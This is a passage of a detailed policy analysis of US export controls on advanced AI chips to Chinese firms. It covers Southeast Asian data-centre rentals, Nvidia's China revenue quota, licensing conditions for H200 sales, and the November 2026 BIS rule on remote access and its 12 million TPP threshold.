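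BIS did not define what counts as a bona fide operator. The law firm Baker McKenzie suggests that the term could cover several kinds of business in the data-centre industry, and advises operators to recheck their obligations whenever they take on new clients or add capacity. Presumably a real cloud company with a Chinese parent would qualify and a shell company set up to buy chips for someone else would not, but operators have to guess about cases in between. In practice the clause let restricted companies' subsidiaries keep using chips that their suppliers should not have sold them without a licence.

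Baker McKenzie also notes that it has been unclear since 2023 whether a company can have more than one "ultimate parent". BIS's guidance arguably prolongs the doubt by referring to "ultimate parent companies" in the plural. The answer could decide whether a data centre owned equally by a Malaysian group and a Chinese group needs a licence for every chip.

Neither the May 2025 statement nor the May 2026 guidance required a licence merely because a Chinese company would rent the chips for ordinary commercial work. A seller could comply with the statement as long as it had no reason to suspect a military use, and with the guidance by confirming that Aolani was not Chinese. ByteDance could then rent all 36,000 chips.

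### Nvidia's limit on Chinese business

In early November 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue from customers outside China. Sales staff and regional managers had passed on the condition verbally during the summer. It applied worldwide, but only to future contracts.

Nvidia's public statement did not mention a quota. The company said that Washington has long wanted cloud providers to use American technology and seek customers anywhere. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* notes that the policy does not seem to appear in any official document. That makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether Nvidia enforces it. It is unclear whether a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary counts as a customer outside China. If it does, a Chinese group could help a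 cloud company meet the quota by signing the contract through Singapore.

The quota would most affect small companies with one big tenant. If Aolani added a $2.5 billion cluster for ByteDance to the $100 million of hardware it already had, nearly all its revenue would come from a Chinese customer. To reach 51 per cent, it would need about the same amount of business from elsewhere, and a Singapore-based cloud provider told the *Financial Times* that enough international customers outside America were difficult to find. The quota would have little effect on large providers. If a cloud company with 100,000 chips charged every customer the same price, it could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese developers and still comply.

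A limit on revenue share is therefore a poor way to restrict Chinese access to computing power, which depends on the absolute number of chips. The limit does make it harder to set up a cloud company solely to serve a Chinese client. Nvidia also cut the number of Asian companies authorised to buy its AI chips by more than half in 2026 and introduced stricter compliance checks, which may have done more to limit resale.

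Nvidia had commercial reasons to act before the government did. A voluntary limit that let Chinese companies make up almost half of each cloud provider's business would have cost Nvidia far less than a licensing rule, and could have helped it argue against one.

### How the Megaspeed affair changed the politics

Trump administration officials had argued for much of the previous two years over how far to limit chip sales to Southeast Asian data centres. Those who took a hard line on China saw the data centres as a way around the ban on sales. Their opponents, most prominently Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, did not want to restrict American companies' business in Asia. In mid-November 2026 Swanson and colleagues reported that Lutnick was advocating a less stringent version of the controls under discussion.

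They also reported that Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm Lutnick once led and his sons now run, had worked for Bitdeer as a sales agent for a share offering of up to $1 billion in 2026. They found no evidence that this influenced Lutnick, and the Commerce Department says he has complied with all ethics agreements.

The Megaspeed scandal weakened the opponents of tighter controls. Press reports said that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, whom American officials suspect of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The Chinese government rejected the spying claim, Jensen Huang told senators that he did not believe it, and Singapore said that it had not investigated her for espionage. He resigned in November. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, less than two weeks later, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

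Commerce and Justice published their account of the Megaspeed investigation during his absence, and BIS's rule on remote access took effect two days later, on 19 November. The blacklisting followed on the day he returned. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said he had long wanted to blacklist Megaspeed and that other departments had pushed for it, but that "Commerce had the pen". Officials had been debating a rule long before the public knew about the affair, and the timing suggests that the scandal broke a deadlock.

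Congress also took more interest in the trade. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, listed "remote access workarounds" alongside smuggling and third-country intermediaries as ways of evading or violating the controls (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that Jensen Huang had successfully lobbied against chip restrictions in the previous year's defence bill and that members were working to pass them this year. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

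Jensen Huang's main argument for selling to Chinese companies had been that it makes them dependent on American technology. The affair made him a much less credible advocate for that argument, though it does not refute it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *I need to be more careful* (2026), he testified that he learned of the federal investigation into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024" and that his relationship with Alice Huang ran from late 2024 until early 2026, so he was still seeing her when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in mid-2025. He also told senators that he had not reported the relationship to Nvidia's board or the government.

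The lawful trade has suffered too. Within a week of the new rule, Nvidia told the companies that build its servers to stop shipping them to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Some of Aolani's bankers then stopped issuing about $500 million in credit, and ByteDance may abandon the project.

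## Customer checks as a condition of selling H200 chips to China

While Chinese companies were renting Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia, the Trump administration began letting them apply to buy slightly older chips and keep them in China. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a 25 per cent cut. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the licensing terms in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. The rule requires Chinese buyers to prevent the Chinese military and other barred users from using the chips, including over a network.

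### What the rule changed

BIS had presumed since 2023 that it would deny licences to send advanced chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, though it may still refuse them. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. The H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 (15,832) but faster memory, meets both limits. AMD's MI325X also meets them, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a manufacturer cannot qualify by designing a new chip for China that falls just under the limits.

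The relaxation covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for shipments from third countries and for restricted companies' operations elsewhere. Alibaba might therefore get a licence for H200s in Hangzhou, but its Singapore subsidiary would likely be refused, although American officials would probably find a data centre in Singapore easier to inspect.

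Factories in Taiwan make the H200, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States before sending them to China. The rule does not mention the government's 25 per cent cut, but Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* explains that this detour lets the government collect it as an import tariff.

### Supply, volume, testing and military use

The exporter, usually Nvidia or AMD, must certify, among other things, that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips or divert factory capacity from those orders. Read strictly, this would stop exports whenever capacity is short, because an H200 made for Alibaba takes a production slot that another chip could have used. Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025) reports that Nvidia was making very few H200s in December 2025 because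 it was concentrating on newer chips. Nvidia then increased production for China, so either it had spare capacity or BIS does not read the condition strictly.

The volume limit is easier to check. The aggregate TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the manufacturer has shipped to customers for use in the United States since the product went on sale there. To send 600,000 H200s to China, Nvidia must have shipped at least 1.2 million to customers in the United States. Because US shipments are counted from the product's launch, the limit is loosest for chips that have been selling there for years.

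An independent laboratory must then test every shipment, or a sample of it, in the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. BIS's press release, quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), describes the tests as verifying "performance and security", but the regulation requires the laboratory to confirm only the chip's technical specifications.

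The rule requires the exporter to confirm, without specifying any proof, that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons uses or users. The exporter must also confirm that no party to the sale is on the Entity List.

### Keeping barred users off the chips

In the same confirmation, the exporter must state that nobody in those barred groups will get remote access to the chips. BIS could impose this without treating rental as an export, because in its 2009 opinion it had kept the power to attach such conditions to the export of a computer.

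To support the confirmation, the exporter must submit to BIS the buyer's description of its own KYC procedures. BIS wrote in its explanation of the rule that the buyer would use "rigorous" procedures, but the regulation sets no minimum. The 2024 proposal for American cloud companies prescribed the data to collect, but the January rule leaves this to the buyer's description or to any conditions BIS writes into an individual licence.

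The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users who will rent the chips as IaaS and who are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. These are seven of the 22 D:5 countries, plus Macau. Because China is included, a Chinese cloud company has to name nearly every customer it expects to rent H200s to, however small. Listing a customer does not bar it, but BIS can use the list to look for military connections and ask questions before it grants the licence. The regulation sets no schedule for reporting customers who arrive later.

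If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not transfer the weights of models trained on them to any user not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. The buyer also may not give barred parties remote access to algorithms trained on the chips. These terms fit poorly with the Chinese practice of publishing model weights. Read literally, they would forbid Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, from training a model on H200s and releasing it for anyone to download, because that would transfer the weights to undisclosed users, including the Chinese military.

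BIS does not seem to have estimated the cost of any of this work. It expected 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application.

### ByteDance's application

Within days of Trump's announcement, ByteDance asked Nvidia about buying H200s. Under the rule Nvidia is the applicant, so it had to collect from ByteDance a description of its know-your-customer (KYC) procedures, a list of its remote users and an account of its physical security. If the application had lacked the required certifications, or a commitment to provide them before export, BIS would have reviewed it under a presumption of denial.

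BIS normally sends an application, with proposed conditions, to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. If they agree, BIS may show the conditions to the applicant, who can suggest changes. The departments then have to agree again. By late January 2026 the government was willing to approve the ByteDance sale, but Nvidia had not accepted the KYC condition as drafted, according to The Korea Herald's *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions set by Trump*. Nvidia said that it was only an intermediary, could not accept conditions on its customers' behalf, and needed terms that were "commercially practical".

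*He Wants This To Go Fast* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) recounts a later Semafor report that officials in the dispute wanted sellers to identify a buyer's cloud customers before shipping any chips, and to investigate every buyer that ordered more than a few thousand. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called the first requirement a deal-killer, and the company pushed to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips. Even 20,000 H200s have an aggregate TPP of roughly 317 million, about 26 times the trigger BIS later set for rentals abroad. BIS said it routinely works with companies on licence conditions and that all four departments approve the final versions.

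Nvidia also asked its Chinese customers for comments on the draft. Alibaba and ByteDance sent edits, and Teter passed on their position in a call with government agencies, according to a congressional summary of his testimony described in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. It is not clear whether Commerce adopted any of the edits. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a hearing in February that Nvidia had to live with the conditions, according to Lawder and Alper's *Nvidia doit s'accommoder des garde-fous entourant ses ventes de puces d'IA*.

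By May, ByteDance was one of ten Chinese companies with US permission to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*. ByteDance still needed the Chinese government's permission. It received about 10,000 chips in the summer, around eight months after its first inquiry.

### Whether BIS can check a buyer inside China

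BIS wrote that it would routinely confirm the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate". It has good methods for some of them. The testing laboratory is American, and BIS can compare export records with Nvidia's American sales and check the remote users a buyer names against its own lists.

It has no comparable way to find a user whom the buyer left out. Finding one would require the operator's login records, but the operator is in China, answers to Chinese law and has little reason to help. BIS relies on Nvidia, which relies on the buyer, which relies on what its tenants say. Lawmakers who questioned Nvidia's executives in December 2026 also doubted Nvidia's own oversight. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, concluded that Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of export-control compliance (Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s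 export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026)).

The checks are also harder in China than elsewhere. A Malaysian data centre has to find out whether a tenant's ultimate parent is Chinese, which company registers often show. Nearly every tenant of a Chinese data centre is Chinese, so its operator has to find out which of them work for the military. American agencies themselves disagree about which companies do. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, which the Pentagon had put on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. That list is separate from the Entity List and does not in itself bar a company from buying chips.

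The few known details of the screening raise doubts about it. Every Nvidia and AMD application rated the risk of diversion as "low", according to the House committee quoted in RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026). *New York Times* reporters found empty offices at the listed addresses of New Matrix and Maginfra, two companies that the applications named as installers. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* adds that New Matrix's owners have ties to a private equity firm under US restrictions. A visit to either address would have raised the question of smuggling, though an empty office does not prove it.

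Reuters also reported that a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US blacklist. The account in The Straits Times does not say how the university got them. Military-linked bodies were already seeking H200s on the grey market before any licensed sales began, so the chips may have been smuggled rather than obtained through a lapse in a licensed buyer's checks.

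BIS's one means of pressure is to refuse the next licence. That works only while the buyer wants more chips from Nvidia, and it cannot recover those already delivered.

### Licences, shipments and the halt

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in export-control law to publish the normally confidential licensing records for the H200 and MI325X (the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026)). By 11 May, Nvidia and AMD had submitted 21 applications to sell more than 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies, and BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter.

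*US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, by Eastland and Ford, reports that BIS granted Alibaba 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it requested, but approved the full requests from Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The speed of approval is in dispute. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to move faster, sometimes over other agencies' objections, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* and Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026).

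China's own restrictions limited H200 sales more than the American conditions did. In January Chinese customs blocked shipments of the chips, and suppliers paused production, although Nvidia had expected more than a million orders (Report's *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments* (2026)). Beijing wanted companies to buy domestic chips, and it reportedly feared that chips passing through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities. The American testing requirement probably added to that fear.

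Deliveries began in the summer. By 19 August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China's planning agency approved each purchase and that most of each company's licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland (CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*).

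Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter ending 25 October, about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. The figure covers all licensed chips of the H200's generation, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. An eight-chip H200 server cost around $300,000 in China in late 2025, or about $37,500 per chip. At that price $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips, so Nvidia cannot have booked most of the Hong Kong stockpile as sales in that quarter.

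On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The licensing rule did not change. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further limits on older chips were needed (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*). The sales ban that Congress was preparing to pass in early December targets Blackwell-class chips, according to Eastland.

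### Whether to sell

Kessler defended the January rule by arguing that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang's argument that sales make Chinese companies dependent on American technology also applies here, and the revenue pays for research. He said in May that Huawei would probably have an extraordinary year because Nvidia had "evacuated that market" (Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*). Unlike smuggling, licensed sales also give Washington some information about who uses the chips.

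Opponents reply that the H200 supplies what China most lacks. According to industry sources in Business Day, Chinese chips in late 2025 were adequate for running finished models but could not match the H200 for training new ones. Mast told a hearing in January that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell its chips there freely. When the records came out, Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30 per cent of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*). He doubted that Commerce had done a serious security review (Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*). Three of the four companies were added to the list only in June, after the approvals, but Tencent was already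 on it. BIS answered that the rule adds significant security requirements.

Beijing's response weakened the argument that selling H200s would keep China dependent on American chips. Chinese officials reportedly meant to admit fewer than 200,000 H200s, for training, and wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese chips where they could. China would then use American chips for training, the task its own chips do worst, while its chipmakers kept much of the rest of the market. Legal sales have not displaced smuggling so far either, because so few chips got through legally. By the end of October 2026 an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, on China's unofficial market, three times its price a year earlier.

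## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips in foreign data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could ask who would use an H200 chip bound for China because exporting it there required a licence. Most chips bound for Malaysia or Singapore needed no licence, so BIS had no opportunity to ask. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, created that opportunity. A foreign data centre in any country now needs a licence for its chips if it provides enough computing power to restricted companies. Separately, exports of most controlled chips to five countries that could previously import them freely now need licences.

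The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this phrase as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The rule controls the same chips as earlier rules but uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, because a recent executive order adopted that term.

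### What section 744.24 requires

The central provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. It requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer controlled chips within a country if the party doing so has knowledge that they are destined for a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). The section also covers servers that contain the chips, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory, which other rules control.

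Restricted companies are those that fail the 2023 headquarters test, so a Shenzhen firm's subsidiary in Singapore counts as one. The exact list of countries is slightly uncertain. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names 24 countries in group D:5, including Cambodia, whereas National Law Review counts 22.

The provision covers data centres in every country except the United States. Chips in a Virginia data centre have not left the United States, and an in-country transfer under the EAR takes place within a foreign country. A developer in Shenzhen can therefore still rent thousands of H100s in Virginia without triggering section 744.24. American investigators can reach a provider in Virginia much more easily than one in Malaysia, but the provider in Virginia has no general duty to identify the developer, because BIS never adopted its 2024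 customer-identification proposal.

BIS requires a licence to move the chips or change their use, and the rental is the reason for that requirement. It did not declare rental itself to be an export. WilmerHale still finds it unclear whether BIS has the statutory power to impose every part of the rule.

No licence exceptions are available unless BIS provides otherwise. BIS will review applications for remote access case by case, but it presumes denial for sales of Blackwell chips to restricted companies. On paper, a Chinese developer therefore has a better chance of renting 5,000 of these chips in Malaysia than of buying them there. BIS can also tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a transaction, regardless of what the company knew.

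BIS now also reads a 2023 provision as requiring a licence when a restricted company buys chips through someone else or will use more than half of a data centre's computing power. This test applies alongside the new one and has no minimum quantity. A small operator with 500 H100s that rents 300 of them to one Beijing company is far below the new test's threshold of 12 million TPP but would still need a licence.

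### What 12 million TPP buys

National Law Review converted the threshold into Nvidia's products, since BIS did not:

| Product | TPP of each | Number needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Every large rental that reporters found in Southeast Asia would exceed this threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia amount to roughly seven times the threshold, and ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would amount to about a hundred times.

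A customer just over the threshold could train a model with roughly 2 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, if its chips averaged 35 per cent of their peak speed and all worked on one model. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, so 758 H100s running at their peak for 90 days would perform 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Real training runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

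A cluster of 758 H100s provides substantial computing power, though little by the standards of the largest developers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. In 90 days, 758 H100s supply 1.6 million chip-hours, nearly 60 per cent of that total, and they would match it in five months. But V3 is two years old. The AI Diffusion Rule and President Biden's 2023 order on AI both used a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify the largest training runs. Running at 35 per cent of peak performance, 758 H100s would need 12 years to reach it.

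The threshold prevents a Chinese developer from renting enough computing power in one place to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but not from renting enough to train a good mid-sized model, adapt an existing one or run a finished one for customers. Like the Diffusion Rule's threshold for training runs, this one will become less restrictive as training methods improve, unless BIS lowers it.

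Because TPP is a rate, the length of a rental does not count towards the limit. A tenant that keeps 750 H100s for two years uses eight times as much compute as one that keeps them for 90 days, but neither rental needs a licence under section 744.24.

### Counting customers and sites

Suppose a Malaysian operator with 5,000 H100s rents 600 to a Chinese games company and 200 to an unrelated Chinese software firm. The rentals come to 9.5 million and 3.2 million TPP respectively. Neither exceeds the threshold alone, but their total of 12.7 million does. Whether the operator needs a licence depends on whether the rule adds the two customers together, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes that BIS did not clearly resolve this.

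Other law firms interpret the count in different ways. WilmerHale says it covers the access that "companies" within the rule's scope receive at a data centre, which suggests one total for all of them. Katten refers to access for "a" restricted company and advises operators to track computing power per customer group. On Katten's reading, the Malaysian operator's larger customer is 2.5 million TPP under the limit, so the operator needs no licence. On WilmerHale's reading, the operator needed a licence as soon as it rented the 158th chip to the software firm.

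BIS's wording is unclear on whether to count each company's chips separately or together. The regulation refers to companies in the plural, while the preamble's description of the same provision refers to "an entity". Counting separately fits BIS's aim of keeping restricted companies from training advanced models, because two unrelated tenants with separate clusters cannot train a larger model than the tenant with the larger cluster could alone. But an operator could then rent 750 H100s to each of 50 Chinese companies, 37,500 in all, without a licence, as long as none of them had a common parent or worked together. An operator that cannot tell whether two tenants are connected would be safer adding their chips together, and the rule gives BIS reason to expect that it will.

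The threshold also applies to the combined total across "linked data centers". Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements* (2026) quotes BIS as defining these by networking that lets separate facilities "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". A digital link is enough for sites to be counted together. Without the linked-site provision, an operator could put 700 H100s for ByteDance in each of three buildings in Johor and stay below the limit in all of them.

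Most large clouds balance work across sites, so the whole network may count as one. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves restricted companies from the rest. This could reduce the amount of computing power that counts and would make the restricted customers easier to monitor.

The definition does not obviously cover a customer that divides its rentals among several operators. A Chinese developer could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators in ten countries, and each operator would be within its limit. The chips would be too far apart to train one large model efficiently, but adequate for running finished models or many small experiments. If the developer's own software balanced the work among the ten sites, BIS might argue that the developer had linked them, although no single operator would be able to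 tell.

Hourly rental also makes aggregate TPP harder to measure, since a customer may use 100 chips in the morning and 900 in the afternoon. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators will have to devise their own reliable way of measuring it, and advises them to document the method.

### Changes of use and customers' customers

A licence may be needed when chips are first delivered or when their use later changes. Suppose a Norwegian data centre lawfully imported 5,000 H100s in 2025 for Norwegian customers, and in January 2027 wants to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Hangzhou. Although the chips are neither moved nor sold, BIS treats the change to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a licence first.

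According to Steptoe, the requirement binds anyone in possession of the chips, including people who had no part in the original export. A company that buys used servers from the Norwegian operator takes on the same duty. A change of tenant could also leave the equipment securing a loan in breach of American law. Katten advises lenders to add export-control checks to their underwriting and treat breaches as events of default.

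The threshold covers access provided "to or for" restricted companies, so it can also apply when another company signs the rental contract. BIS interprets "for" broadly in the preamble. Holland & Knight quotes three situations it covers, in which a customer from outside the D:5 countries trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to such a company.

If the rule did not cover the first two situations, a Singaporean software house could rent 2,000 H100s in Johor, train a model to a Chinese carmaker's order and deliver the result. The third situation is much broader. A French developer might rent 5,000 chips in Sweden to train a general-purpose model, then license a copy to a bank in Shanghai among hundreds of other clients. Under a literal reading, the developer is providing a model to a restricted company, so the Swedish operator would need a licence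 if it knew. BIS probably does not want to license every data centre whose tenants have a Chinese client. But the phrase does not distinguish a model made for one Chinese buyer from a product on general sale, and it leaves unclear whether an ordinary chatbot subscription amounts to "providing" the model behind it.

The knowledge requirement limits how widely this reading applies, since an operator normally has little idea who its tenants' clients are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that operators may therefore have to rewrite their contracts to get that information, and that their tenants may have to do the same.

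BIS also removed the usual allowance for small amounts of American content. A foreign-made product that contains only a small share of controlled American parts normally falls outside the EAR when someone ships it from one foreign country to another. A shipper can no longer rely on this allowance if it knows, at any point in the product's development, production or use, that the product will serve a data centre over the threshold. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) compares this to the "see-through" principle in American arms regulations, under which an American military part stays controlled after a foreign manufacturer builds it into something else. The change probably matters less in practice than it seems. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a separate rule already keeps advanced chips under the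 EAR when a foreign company builds them into a server.

### The exception for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply when a data centre provides computing power only for a "commercial recommender system". BIS defines this as a tool exclusively designed and used to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content, based on information such as users' behaviour and past purchases. A system does not qualify if it generates text, images, audio, video or software, or contains a model that can.

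The exception spares some users who pose little military risk but whom a headquarters test would otherwise catch, such as a Chinese online shop choosing which shoes to show a customer. ByteDance would seem to benefit, since TikTok depends on ranking videos. But the exception uses the word "exclusively" twice, so if the same cluster also wrote captions for the videos, ByteDance would lose the exception for the whole cluster. Companies increasingly build recommendation and text generation into one system, so the exception may cover fewer companies over time.

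Anyone who relies on it must send BIS a report that names the restricted company, states the aggregate TPP it receives and describes the checks the reporter carried out. Verification is the weak point. An operator that rents out whole servers usually cannot see what software they run, and it cannot infer the use from the chips because ranking models and chatbots run on the same ones. The report therefore relies on what the tenant told the operator.

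Katten also found that the regulation contradicts its preamble on recommender systems. The regulation exempts them without a time limit, but the preamble allows operators serving them to continue for only 90 days before they need a licence. Regulatory text normally prevails over a preamble, but Katten still advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before they rely on it.

### What a supplier must ask and what it must tell

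Section 744.24 applies only to a party with knowledge, but BIS has made it much harder to claim a lack of knowledge. Under a note to the section, a supplier must obtain enough information about the foreign data centre's own know-your-customer checks to show that the supplier lacked knowledge, and must be able to give that information to BIS. The supplier does not have to investigate the data centre's tenants itself.

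The checks must establish whether any tenant is under "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people or companies in a D:5 country or Macau. This test is wider than the one for who counts as restricted. If a Chinese investor holds 10 per cent of a start-up whose headquarters and ultimate parent are both in Singapore, renting to the start-up does not require a licence, but the data centre must still identify the investor. BIS wrote that it wanted to stop companies avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", and a partial stake is often the only remaining sign of a spin-off. Holland & Knight suspects that the note also extends the meaning of ultimate parent to include control without ownership. The 2024 proposal for American clouds set a 25 per cent floor for ownership, although it also counted anyone with substantial control.

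A server maker might receive an order for 200 eight-chip H100 servers from a data centre in Sweden, where buyers do not otherwise need a licence. The server maker asks the operator how it screens its tenants, who owns them and how much computing power any restricted companies use. If the operator shows that it has two Chinese tenants using 300 chips between them, the server maker can ship. If the operator answers that half the capacity goes to a reseller whose client list is confidential, that is a red flag. Under the rule, a data centre's refusal or inability to answer "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. The server maker can press for the reseller's list, apply for a licence or turn down the order. If it ships anyway and the reseller's client turns out to be ByteDance, it cannot claim in its defence that it did not know.

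This reverses the incentive that weakened the headquarters test. A seller used to be better protected if it learned little about its buyer, as long as nothing it saw counted as a red flag, but now silence is itself a red flag. The change burdens honest operators that cannot answer, and there may be many. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the Malaysian analyst Royce Tan points out that a colocation operator, which provides the building and power while its tenants install their own chips, may have little idea who ends up using them. Most operators also have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and nobody had previously required them to disclose this information.

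When the supplier ships covered items without a licence, it must also notify the recipient that providing more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies will need BIS's authorisation, that whoever begins providing it must obtain that authorisation, and that the recipient must follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance. The supplier must keep a record of the notice. An operator in Sweden that has received one will find it difficult to argue later that it did not know about the rule.

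These duties depend on how well the data centre carries out its own checks. The supplier must have "sufficient information", but, unlike in its 2024 proposal, BIS has not listed the data to collect. A careless data centre could produce a policy document that satisfies a supplier eager to make the sale.

### Services that were already running

Section 744.24 has no general exemption for existing customers. A data centre that was already providing "a significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies before the rule was published, and wants to continue, must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 (90 days after 19 November 2026) or "face future export restrictions".

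Lawyers disagree about what the operator must do by the deadline. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the operator must already have the licence. A&O Shearman refers to a 90-day "application window", which would make the deadline easier to meet. The rule's text supports the stricter view, which leaves operators dependent on how quickly the agencies process applications. Nvidia's application to sell H200s to ByteDance took months to settle.

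The rule does not define "significant volume" either. A&O Shearman and WilmerHale both think it probably means the 12 million threshold, but BIS used the phrase instead of the number. An operator providing exactly 10 million TPP to a Chinese company therefore cannot be sure it can ignore the deadline.

It is also unclear what the licence would permit. BIS licenses exports, reexports and transfers, and a data centre that goes on serving the same tenant with the same chips does none of these. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. The stated penalty is future export restrictions, so the operator might not be able to buy more chips, but the rule does not state that continued service is itself a violation. A Malaysian operator that has all the chips it needs and a long contract with Alibaba might decide to accept that risk, though it would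 also need American spare parts, software updates and servicing.

The position changes if the arrangement grows. Suppose the Malaysian operator was already running 600 chips for the games company before the rule, and starts renting 200 to the software firm in December. If the rule adds customers together, the December rental takes the operator over the threshold, so it is a new transfer that needs a licence immediately, and the 90 days would not help.

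Applying also carries a risk, because an operator whose main tenant is a Chinese company would be sending BIS evidence of an arrangement that BIS now considers to have violated the 2023 rule. BIS has invited such companies to disclose their violations voluntarily, and Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before accepting.

### Licences for five countries

The second part of the rule requires suppliers to get a licence to send controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, regardless of who rents the chips. BIS imposed this requirement because it believes these countries present an unacceptable risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Shipments already on their way on 19 November could go ahead under the old terms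 if they arrived within 30 days.

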